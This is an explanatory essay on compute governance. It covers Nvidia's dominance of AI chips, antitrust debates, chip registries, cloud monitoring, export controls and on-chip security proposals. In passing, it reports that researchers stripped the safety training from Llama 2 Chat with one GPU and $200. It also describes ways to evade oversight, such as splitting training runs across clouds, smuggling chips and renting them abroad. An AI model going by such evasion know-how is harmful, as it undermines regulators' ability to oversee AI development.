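# How AI compute-governance researchers view Nvidia's concentrated chip supply

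## The AI chip supply chain and the first arguments about its concentration, to 2023

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the hardware that supplies it. The most important hardware is the AI chip, a data-centre chip specialised for AI work, and the American company Nvidia designs more of these than anyone else. Compute governance means using control over compute, or information about it, to pursue policy aims for AI, such as finding out who is training a very large model or keeping the hardware from a rival army. Researchers in this field mostly regard the small number of suppliers as an advantage, because a government that wants to watch or restrict AI needs to deal with only a few firms. Antitrust advocates want more competition among the same firms.

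The field is small. Much of its work comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, and from American think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The tools they study include export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods to listed countries or buyers, or require a license for it. The United States imposed such controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. They also study on-chip governance, which uses security features inside AI chips to help verify or enforce rules on the chips' use. Both tools work best at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that a government can control later steps by controlling those suppliers.

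### From the lithography machine to the cloud

Nvidia is a "fabless" company, meaning it designs and sells chips but owns no factory for making them. It relies on several other firms to turn its designs into working chips.

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The newest chips need patterns so fine that only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light can print them, and no other company sells EUV machines. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, the other two large lithography firms, Nikon and Canon, have not got EUV to work, so they cannot supply the manufacturers of AI chips.

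ASML's machines go to foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest foundry, and its share rises as the chips get more advanced. The OECD puts its share of the most advanced chips at 90% in 2024, and TSMC's leadership stated that year that 99% of the world's AI chips used its technologies. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins a finished processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply essentially all of it.

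Nvidia works at the design stage of the chain. Its main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which began as a chip for video games and does many calculations at once, as AI training requires. AMD sells the closest rival. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips, typically for their own data centres and clouds. The OECD attributes Nvidia's lead to an early start, strong performance and CUDA, the software layer that fits AI programs to Nvidia's hardware and has in effect become the industry standard. Cloud providers are at the end of the chain, filling data centres with chips and renting out the computing time.

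The latest market shares come from several trackers, which do not all measure the same thing. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) report foundry figures from the research firm TrendForce. Park Ji-eun's Korean news report *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (2026) gives Counterpoint Research's memory figures. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiles 2025 estimates for most of the remaining steps.

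| Step | Suppliers and shares | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML 100% | EUV machines only | Akimitsu |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Contract chipmaking of every kind, second quarter of 2026 | Focus Taiwan, Evertiq |
| Packaging | TSMC 90% | The advanced method that AI chips use, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 (rounded) | Park |
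| Chip design | Nvidia over 80% | GPUs for AI, estimate from 2025 | OECD |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google 63% together | Cloud infrastructure services of every kind, 2025 | Akimitsu |

Nvidia is thus one of several concentrated suppliers in the AI chip supply chain, and not the most concentrated. If a court split it into three companies, all three would still depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. The cloud is the least concentrated step. It scores 1,410 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares, and American agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

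The lead can change hands even in a market with few suppliers. In the second quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 64% of HBM revenue and Samsung 15%. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter of 2026, with $8.7 billion to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion, according to Kwon Seo-ah's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). An antitrust lawyer would see this shift as competition, but an official who wants to know where the memory goes would still need to contact only three firms.

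### National security in antitrust decisions

Antitrust, or competition law, prohibits monopolistic conduct, collusion and mergers that harm competition. It centers on market power, a firm's ability to raise prices or set terms without losing most of its customers. In the United States, a monopoly is illegal only if the firm won or kept it through anticompetitive conduct. An authority that wins its case can seek a conduct remedy, which changes how the firm behaves, or a structural remedy, which splits the firm up or makes it sell part of its business.

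Compute-governance researchers first approached antitrust law through national security. In the 2020 paper *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, then a research affiliate at GovAI and a policy researcher at OpenAI, examined eleven American episodes between 1916 and 2015. For each, he asked whether security and economic considerations favored different outcomes and, if so, which prevailed. They conflicted in seven episodes. Security prevailed in all four conflicts dated from 1943 to 1972, and economics prevailed in two of the three later ones.

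Security concerns lost most clearly in the break-up of AT&T's telephone network. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the Senate that the country's strategic forces relied on the network and urged the attorney general to drop the suit, but President Reagan backed the antitrust lawyers. Three years later, however, Reagan halted an antitrust investigation of transatlantic airlines after Britain protested and refused to approve American carriers' discount fares. O'Keefe links the general shift towards economics to the Chicago school, whose view that antitrust should serve efficient markets gained influence from the late 1970s. O'Keefe adds that the shift could reverse if security regains its earlier importance.

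Three conflicts are weak evidence of a trend, and O'Keefe acknowledges the small sample. One of the two in which economic considerations won was not a lawsuit. In 2015 the Pentagon, worried that antitrust agencies were too lenient on mergers between its suppliers, drafted a proposal to review such mergers itself, then withdrew it when the agencies objected. The security officials in this case wanted less concentration, which shows that national security is not always a reason to leave a dominant supplier alone.

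The closest parallel to Nvidia is Qualcomm, the dominant designer of modem chips for phones. The Federal Trade Commission won an injunction against Qualcomm's patent licensing. The Justice Department, which also enforces federal antitrust law, then took the company's side, arguing that the order would cut its research spending and weaken the United States against China in 5G networks. An appeals court suspended the injunction, citing the security concerns. O'Keefe expected more such cases as AI grew in military importance. He also thought existing law left little room for security arguments unless they could be presented as harm to customers, including the government.

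In *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence*, a CSET brief, Foster and Arnold (2020) ask how breaking up the largest technology companies would affect the Pentagon's access to AI. They consider whether smaller firms would innovate more or less, whether they would sell to the military more readily, and whether their tools would leak to adversaries more easily. They offer a framework for these questions but no verdict. Compute bears on the question of innovation. The cost of the biggest AI experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, while the price of a unit of compute took four to twelve years to fall by the same factor, so smaller successors might struggle to keep up. On the other hand, AI start-ups already rented compute from the large companies they competed with, which could price them out. Foster and Arnold suggest shared pools of compute, or an antitrust remedy that requires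 no breakup, a rule that large cloud providers sell to small firms at cost.

Their analysis otherwise equates antitrust with break-ups, as they acknowledge, which makes the conflict with security look sharper than it would if the remedy were a fine or a change in contract terms. Their choice of historical cases has the same effect. They list cases that the Justice Department dropped or postponed during the Second World War, against Standard Oil, DuPont and others, and add the Microsoft case of 2001, in which a judge ordered settlement talks two weeks after the September 11 attacks. O'Keefe left Microsoft out of his eleven cases because security seemed a minor factor.

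Some disagreed from the start. Sitaraman (2020), in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, argued that break-ups would serve national security. O'Keefe summarises that side's reasoning as being that a less concentrated industry innovates more, and that competing with China requires innovation. The dispute is still open. The Institute for Security and Technology's research project *AI Antitrust and National Security* again examines how AI antitrust cases should take security into account, and warns that break-ups or data-sharing orders may have unintended consequences.

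### Belfield and Hua on compute

Unlike this earlier work, *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield and Hua, 2022) examined the chip supply chain as a subject for antitrust in its own right. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who had pointed O'Keefe to the Qualcomm case, wrote it with Shin-Shin Hua. They argued that competition authorities and scholars had focused on data, platform pricing and advertising and had neglected compute. Yet the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every six months from 2010 to 2021, and an advanced chip factory cost around $10 billion and took several years to set up. A revised version under the same title (Belfield, 2023) adds that smaller AI developers were becoming dependent on the large cloud providers, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Google.

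They go through the four main areas of competition law. The leading example on mergers is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, the British company that licenses its processor designs to much of the industry. Regulators feared that Nvidia would restrict or degrade its rivals' access to those designs. Nvidia promised to keep Arm neutral, but the European Commission found the promise inadequate, the American and British authorities also objected, and Nvidia gave up. Belfield's revision concludes that because chip markets are global, a deal needs approval in many places, and opposition from one regulator can be enough to stop it. The episode also counts against Akimitsu's claim that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated steps because they are under foreign or state control, since American and European authorities can reach a foreign supplier, at least for mergers.

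Abuse of dominance covers a powerful firm's conduct towards customers and rivals. Belfield and Hua cite an FTC investigation of Amazon's cloud business, which they expected to examine exclusivity incentives and the bundling of services. State aid concerns governments that favor particular firms. The example here is the European Chips Act of 2022, which for the first time allowed public money to cover the funding gap for a chip factory.

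The fourth area, collusion, bears directly on compute governance, because researchers were already discussing an agreement among chipmakers to put security features into AI chips. Belfield and Hua think such an agreement can be lawful, but that a badly designed one could shut new entrants out of the market. Theirs was the first paper to apply antitrust to compute, and they already saw that antitrust might get in the way of on-chip governance. In *On Labs and Fabs*, which builds on work by O'Keefe and by Belfield and Hua, Aguirre (2024) makes the more general point that a concentrated supply chain could make it easier to set industry standards but could also raise fears of collusion, and that slowing AI down for safety might contradict a policy of promoting competition.

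### Which market does Nvidia dominate?

The 2022 essay names three providers of GPUs and gives Intel 62% of the market, Nvidia 20% and AMD 18%. Belfield and Hua do not state which GPUs these figures count, but they almost certainly count all of them, including the graphics circuits inside ordinary laptop and desktop processors, which Intel sells in enormous numbers. The shares cannot describe AI chips, because Intel's rival AI product has won only a very small part of that market, according to the OECD, compared with more than 80% for Nvidia. The 2023 revision drops the percentages and lists Intel, AMD "and most importantly NVIDIA".

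Antitrust lawyers define a market by asking what a buyer could switch to. A company training a large model cannot switch to laptop graphics chips, so a narrow market that excludes them is the right one for judging Nvidia's power over that company. It is less clear whether the market should include Google's chips, which do similar work but which customers mostly have to rent through Google's cloud. There are arguments for both choices. The definition of the market also matters for memory. Park's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026) reports that Samsung led in DRAM, the broad class of memory chips that includes HBM, in the third quarter of 2026, with 37.8% to SK Hynix's 28.7%. In HBM, however, SK Hynix was ahead a quarter earlier.

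Even so, compute is easier to measure than the other things AI developers need, and this part of Belfield and Hua's argument has lasted. The value of a data set depends on its quality, age, uniqueness and what users have consented to, so it is hard to decide how much data makes a firm dominant. Talent is also hard to compare between companies. Compute sits in physical equipment, which is usually large, and its link to an AI system's performance is better understood. They argue that remedies are simpler too. A court could divide a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, or give competitors access to chips, whereas staff transferred to a new company may leave, and an order to share data may conflict with privacy law. The argument is stronger for cloud providers than for Nvidia, whose main assets are designs, software and engineers, so dividing it would raise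 the same problems as dividing talent.

Belfield later co-led the 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which O'Keefe co-wrote. It relies on much the same properties: compute is easy to detect, withhold and count, and it comes from very few suppliers. But the paper treats this concentration as an advantage for governments that want to oversee AI.

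## The 2024 argument that concentration makes AI governable

In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and 17 colleagues made the detailed case for governing AI through its chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that governments can act on compute more easily than on the other things AI developers need, and that compute matters enough to justify the effort. The amount used to train notable AI systems had grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years, mostly because developers spent more on ever larger groups of chips.

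Nineteen people wrote the 2024 paper, and five of them, including O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write in their GovAI summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that it is healthy to suspect a bias towards AI developers. OpenAI has conflicting interests in the concentration of chip suppliers. It buys enormous quantities of chips and would gain from cheaper ones, but it might also gain from rules that small competitors struggle to follow. The nineteen disagree about which of the policies they describe would be desirable.

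### Four properties of compute

Detectability means that outsiders can notice large-scale AI work. Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and housing such a cluster requires permits and a large power supply. But a satellite image of a data centre does not show which models run inside, and an owner might build underground.

A thing is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can unplug it. Two customers also cannot use the same computing time. But anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

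Quantifiability means that officials can measure compute in standard units, which don't exist for a researcher's talent. They can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

Supply chain concentration means that a few firms carry out key steps in making the chips. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and compare it with the other inputs, and with the finished product:

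| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are broad judgments. Trained models also come from few suppliers, but that concentration is of little use to a regulator because someone who steals a model can easily copy it and run it on a small number of unmonitored computers.

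### Why slow entry matters

Sastry and colleagues say that concentration strengthens the other three properties. A government can exclude a buyer only if every seller refuses, and it is easier to persuade or compel one seller than fifty. Counting chips is easier when nearly all of the advanced ones come from the same company's factories. Inspectors can also use production records to learn how many chips exist, and so how many to look for. Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate nuclear exports.

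The argument also depends on the supply chain being "inelastic", meaning that output cannot rise quickly and new firms face high barriers to entry. EUV lithography machines, for example, took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. If entry were easy, even a monopoly would give a government little control, because a buyer who was cut off could turn to a new supplier or pay for one to start up. High barriers to entry may therefore matter more to a regulator than having a single supplier.

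Antitrust authorities see the same barriers as a problem, because they let a monopolist raise prices without attracting competitors. But the barriers are higher at some points in the supply chain than at others. Several technology companies have started designing AI chips, while ASML is still the only company selling EUV lithography machines. The argument from slow entry is therefore stronger for ASML and TSMC than for Nvidia.

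### What governments could do with it

Sastry and colleagues group the uses of compute under three capacities. One is visibility, the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. Cloud providers could report very large training runs, for example. A few providers own most of the suitable data centres outside China, so their reports would cover much of the field.

Allocation is the ability to change who gets compute. Export controls deny it to some countries, while public computing centres give it to universities and could give it to poorer countries. A few governments can make these decisions for the rest of the world because the supply chain runs through their territory.

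Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to violations of rules. A regulator could have a cloud provider cut off a customer, or have chip designers build limits into the hardware. One limit would slow communication with chips outside an approved group, so that a buyer could not combine thousands of them to train a large model. Another would require several parties to approve a risky training run with digital signatures. Sastry and colleagues emphasize that these hardware ideas, a form of on-chip governance, were highly speculative in 2024.

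### A batch of chips in the registry

An international AI chip registry would use concentration most directly. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of AI chips to a shared ledger, which auditors could check. Sastry and colleagues only sketch the idea, so the numbers and some of the steps below are illustrative.

Suppose TSMC makes 10,000 chips for Nvidia. It gives each one an identifier, perhaps derived from tiny physical irregularities unique to that chip, and enters it in the ledger. The firm that packages and tests the chips, often TSMC itself, reports that 9,500 work and that it has scrapped the rest. Nvidia then reports selling 8,000 to a manufacturer that builds servers for a cloud provider, and 1,500 to a reseller. The server manufacturer reports delivering its 8,000, and the cloud provider confirms that they arrived and names the data centre. The reseller reports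 selling all 1,500, but its customers confirm only 1,300.

An auditor who compares the entries will ask the reseller about the missing 200 chips. Inspectors can also visit the data centres and check the chips' identifiers, much as export officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are still there.

Concentration helps most at the start of this chain. If one company makes nearly all advanced AI chips, its entries in the registry account for nearly all of them. TSMC could in theory leave some chips out, but inspectors could check by putting instruments on its production machines or looking for undeclared purchases of materials. A secret factory for unregistered "ghost chips" would be extremely hard to build. Tracking is harder in the middle of the chain, because almost anyone can become a reseller. If a court split Nvidia into three companies, the registry would receive three sets of sales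 reports, but TSMC's count would still cover all the chips and resellers would still be the main problem.

Other difficulties have little to do with the number of suppliers. Nobody had settled how to add an identifier to a chip cheaply without damaging it. Governments would have to decide which small buyers to exempt and how to keep corrupt officials from misusing the records. And the registry would show where the chips are, but not what their owners do with them.

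### Watching through the cloud

Cloud providers are better placed to see how customers use the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose four roles for them in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which appeared a month after the larger paper and shares three of its authors. Providers would secure AI models against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report, and enforce rules by limiting access. Banks already do similar work against money laundering, and there are far fewer large compute providers than banks.

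Providers' billing systems already contain much of the information. A provider can estimate a rough ceiling on the size of any model a customer could have trained by multiplying the number of chips rented, their top speed, the rental time and the share of that speed the customer is likely to achieve. Telling training apart from other work is harder. In one research data set, software distinguished between types of AI workload with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

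Customers might also split a training run among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. If the next generation of models needs ten times the threshold, a developer would have to use more than ten providers, each with a great deal of spare capacity. Few providers are that large. More competition would make oversight harder here, since evasion would be easier with thirty large clouds to choose from. The providers could share customer information to catch evaders, but doing so may break antitrust law.

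The same work also contains an argument for antitrust. Google trains models in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to their compute providers, Microsoft and Amazon. A provider that profits from a developer's progress has a reason to help it file false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers, and add that limiting such partnerships, "including via antitrust law", could improve oversight. Having few cloud providers helps a regulator only if those providers are reasonably independent of the companies they monitor.

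The researchers expect their proposals to have a limited effect on competition because the rules would cover only the largest workloads, and they leave a full antitrust analysis to others. But elsewhere they warn that the cost of compliance could keep smaller providers out and strengthen the biggest ones.

### The economics of a cap on chips

To slow AI down as a whole, a government could limit how many AI chips companies produce each year. Sastry and colleagues discuss such a quota and identify several problems with it. Prices would probably rise, which would hurt users who already struggle to afford compute. Companies would invest less in factories, so output might take years to recover after the government lifted the limit. Officials also couldn't choose who gets the chips, although the higher prices would exclude some buyers.

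It is less obvious whether chipmakers would gain from a cap on output. Caps often benefit competing firms because scarcity raises prices, but a monopolist already limits output to maximize its profit. Suppose the price of a chip in dollars is 100 minus the number sold, and each chip costs $20 to make. Firms in full competition would expand until they sold 80 chips at $20 each and made no profit. A cap of 60 chips would raise the price to $40 and give them a total profit of $1,200. A monopolist would choose to sell only 40 chips, at $60 each, for a profit of $1,600. A cap of 30 would raise the price to $70 but reduce its profit to $1,500.

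Sastry and colleagues think the real industry is closer to a monopoly. Chipmakers already have substantial power to set prices, so a quota would probably cut their profits, and these powerful firms would keep fighting it. Their reasoning also implies, though they do not spell this out, that successful antitrust action should speed up AI development. A firm with market power sells fewer chips than competing firms would, so more competition should make chips cheaper and more plentiful. The effect would be smaller if TSMC's factories were already running at full capacity, because new chip designers would compete for the same production.

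They also consider a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them gradually. Paying market prices would preserve chipmakers' incentive to build factories, but the chips would lose value in storage, and the officials in charge would have extraordinary power over a whole technology.

### Reservations and guardrails

The supply chain may become less concentrated, and Sastry and colleagues accept that this could make compute harder to govern. They note in a footnote that competition authorities in Britain and the United States have been exploring ways to increase competition in these markets, but do not say whether the authorities should succeed. Change has been slow. In 2025 the OECD still found high barriers to entry and often only a few suppliers at each level of the supply chain.

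Their discussion of private power is brief and a little awkward. In the main text they describe control over computation as fairly widely distributed, but in a footnote they concede that the supply of AI chips and large data centres is extremely concentrated. They add that compute providers do not seem to use this power for political or ideological purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future." This will do little to reassure antitrust advocates, since a company can overcharge its customers without any political aim.

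The dangers of government control get more attention. Companies could capture the regulator and turn it against their rivals, and officials could use their control of compute to suppress dissent. Remote off-switches and central databases would attract hackers. Reports on training runs could reveal trade secrets or private data, and extra checks could slow a productive industry. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) concede that "some things are better ungoverned" in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, a short version of the argument.

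Withholding chips also gives people reasons to get around the restriction, which they can do by smuggling chips, renting them through a foreign cloud or using larger numbers of weaker ones. In the longer run, American controls strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. If China succeeded, the concentration that made the controls possible would be gone. Using the controls can therefore weaken them, which is a reason to reserve them for the more serious risks.

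Technical progress also weakens control. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, although the most advanced models keep needing more. Some specialized models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. Changing a finished model can take even less. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Compute governance therefore works best for a small number of very large, general models.

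Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails. Governments should exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from regulation, which would exempt nearly all chips, since only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. They should use methods that protect privacy, and they should restrict compute in advance only where the possible harm is too great to compensate for afterwards. They should review the rules at least once a year. Finally, the law should limit what regulators can demand and let courts review their decisions. These guardrails mainly restrain the government, and none addresses chipmakers' market power.

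### What has changed, and what the paper leaves open

Some of the facts from February 2024 are out of date. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%, somewhat higher than the OECD's more recent estimate, though the two may not measure quite the same market. TSMC and ASML are about as dominant as before. The law has changed more, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which both 2024 papers used as a leading example. The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners of very large clusters to report them. No publicly known model had used that much compute at the time, but developers have since passed the threshold.

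In the larger paper's passages on concentration, Sastry and colleagues treat the small number of suppliers as a fact that governments can use. They neither defend Nvidia's position there nor oppose antitrust action against it. Elsewhere they worry that public spending on cloud credits could reinforce the power of the largest providers, and they discuss moving compute from big companies to universities and start-ups. In his 2023 revision of the essay with Hua, Belfield, one of the three lead authors, had urged competition authorities to pay more attention to compute.

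Still, if having few suppliers makes oversight easier, having more should make it at least somewhat harder. How much harder depends on where in the supply chain the new suppliers appear. A second supplier of EUV machines, or a second foundry as good as TSMC, would give buyers an alternative if they were cut off. A new chip designer that relies on TSMC would make much less difference.

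## Chip controls in practice and Nvidia's opposition, 2022 to 2026

The United States first used the AI chip chokepoint against China on October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licenses to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and some of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround a year later by dropping the test of data-exchange speed and judging chips on their processing power. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

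The foreign direct product rule lets BIS regulate exports of the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. The rule applies American export law to many goods made abroad with American technology. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, it covers nearly every advanced chip.

### Two years of reversals

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to extend the chip control system to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of some advanced AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the framework as a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. Industry and allied governments protested,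 and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

Policy on China changed more abruptly. The Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and three months later told Nvidia it could resume selling the H20, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, as ABC News reports in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

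The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that announcement into a rule in January. The rule applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are far above the limit.

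An exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that production for China will not take foundry capacity from chips for American users. The foundry condition reflects how concentrated the supply chain is, because chips for both countries compete for the same production lines at TSMC. Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume of the same product shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

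Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a license for chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H200s. The rule counts linked data centres together. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers years after buying its chips also needs a license, and those that already serve them have 90 days to get one.

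| Sale or use | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips to buyers in China | License, with a presumption of denial |
| H200-class chips from the United States to buyers in China | License, with case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations in other countries | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP | License, with case-by-case review |
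| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale |

The November rule also tightens a control on foundries and packaging firms. They must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless it comes from an approved designer or they can overcome the presumption in another way. BIS has now removed some of those other ways for designers in certain countries. The control would still work if Nvidia had ten rivals of its own size, provided they all used TSMC, but BIS would have more designers to vet, and a young company would find the vetting harder than an established one.

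Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November 2026 even though it had American approval, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The January rule also covers an AMD chip, the MI325X, but Nvidia holds so much of the market that its decision largely ended the trade the government had allowed.

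### Putting the rules on the chip

Export controls apply when a chip is sold and have little influence over what happens to it afterwards. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, calls them "lackluster as a stand-alone solution". To be effective, they have to cover many buyers, which hurts American companies, annoys partner countries and encourages manufacturers to design American technology out of their supply chains. Broad controls are also hard to enforce, and smuggling was already under way. The November 2026 rule is consistent with this assessment, since BIS had to add five countries and data centres worldwide to protect a restriction on one country.

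Aarne and colleagues propose two kinds of on-chip governance. One is an operating license that would need renewing, like a software subscription. A security module on the chip would check at intervals for a valid key from the manufacturer or a regulator, and would block the chip without one. If a company exported 1,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia and inspectors later found 300 missing, the issuer could disable the missing chips without finding them, by refusing to renew their keys.

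Verification would let a chip's user prove claims about what the chip has done, such as how much compute a training run used. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose reports outsiders can check without seeing the user's data. Neither method requires secret monitoring or a back door.

Much of the technology already exists. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorized applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But few commercial versions could withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS therefore recommends introducing the security features in stages. Firmware updates could first add a simple operating license to chips bound for risky destinations. Later chips would show permanent marks if someone opened them, which is enough where inspectors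 can visit. The chips after those would resist tampering. Adequate security would take leading firms an estimated 18 months to four years to develop.

The main recommendation is an executive order creating a working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to get these mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips. The Commerce Department would promise chip designers access to foreign markets if they built in specified features. The government would also pay outsiders to find weaknesses and would coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

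This plan depends much more on having few countries in the supply chain than on having few chip designers. CNAS argues that a handful of allied governments could ensure that every advanced chip has the mechanisms. Each additional designer would need its own secure module and more testing, though common NIST standards would reduce the extra work. Competition might even help, because a designer that built the features early could win markets that its rivals were not allowed to enter, whereas a monopolist has less reason to worry about a rival moving first.

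In a later CNAS publication, *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue that selling chips to China outright reduces the American lead in AI for little benefit. The owner of rented chips can cut off a customer's access, so renting offers some of the advantages of an operating license without any new hardware.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would put a modest version of chip security into law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for exported AI chips that can reveal whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The mechanism could be hardware, software or a program of site visits, and the definition does not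 require an off-switch.

One candidate is to verify a chip's location by "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds is at most 400 kilometers away. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip could be far away or the network congested.

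Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, since a smuggler with notice can display borrowed chips or move incriminating equipment. Rehman also finds the deadlines too long and assumes that industry pressure extended them. The objection to predictable visits is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

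In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill and two others to the annual defense act. Chow (2026) reported China's protest in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Of the other two bills, the MATCH Act aims to get allies such as the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the package on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. The package was not yet law on December 4.

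### How well the chokepoint held

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be around 1.2 million chips if they used as much power per chip as Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster, and fewer if they were newer chips, which draw more power and do more work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

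That is a very large leak for a system with a few easily watched suppliers, and it happens further down the supply chain, among resellers, server companies and small cloud providers. Still, the smuggling is evidence that the controls had some effect, because a company that could buy enough good chips from Huawei would have little reason to take the legal risk of buying Nvidia's on the black market. The demand for rented chips is further evidence of this. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule.

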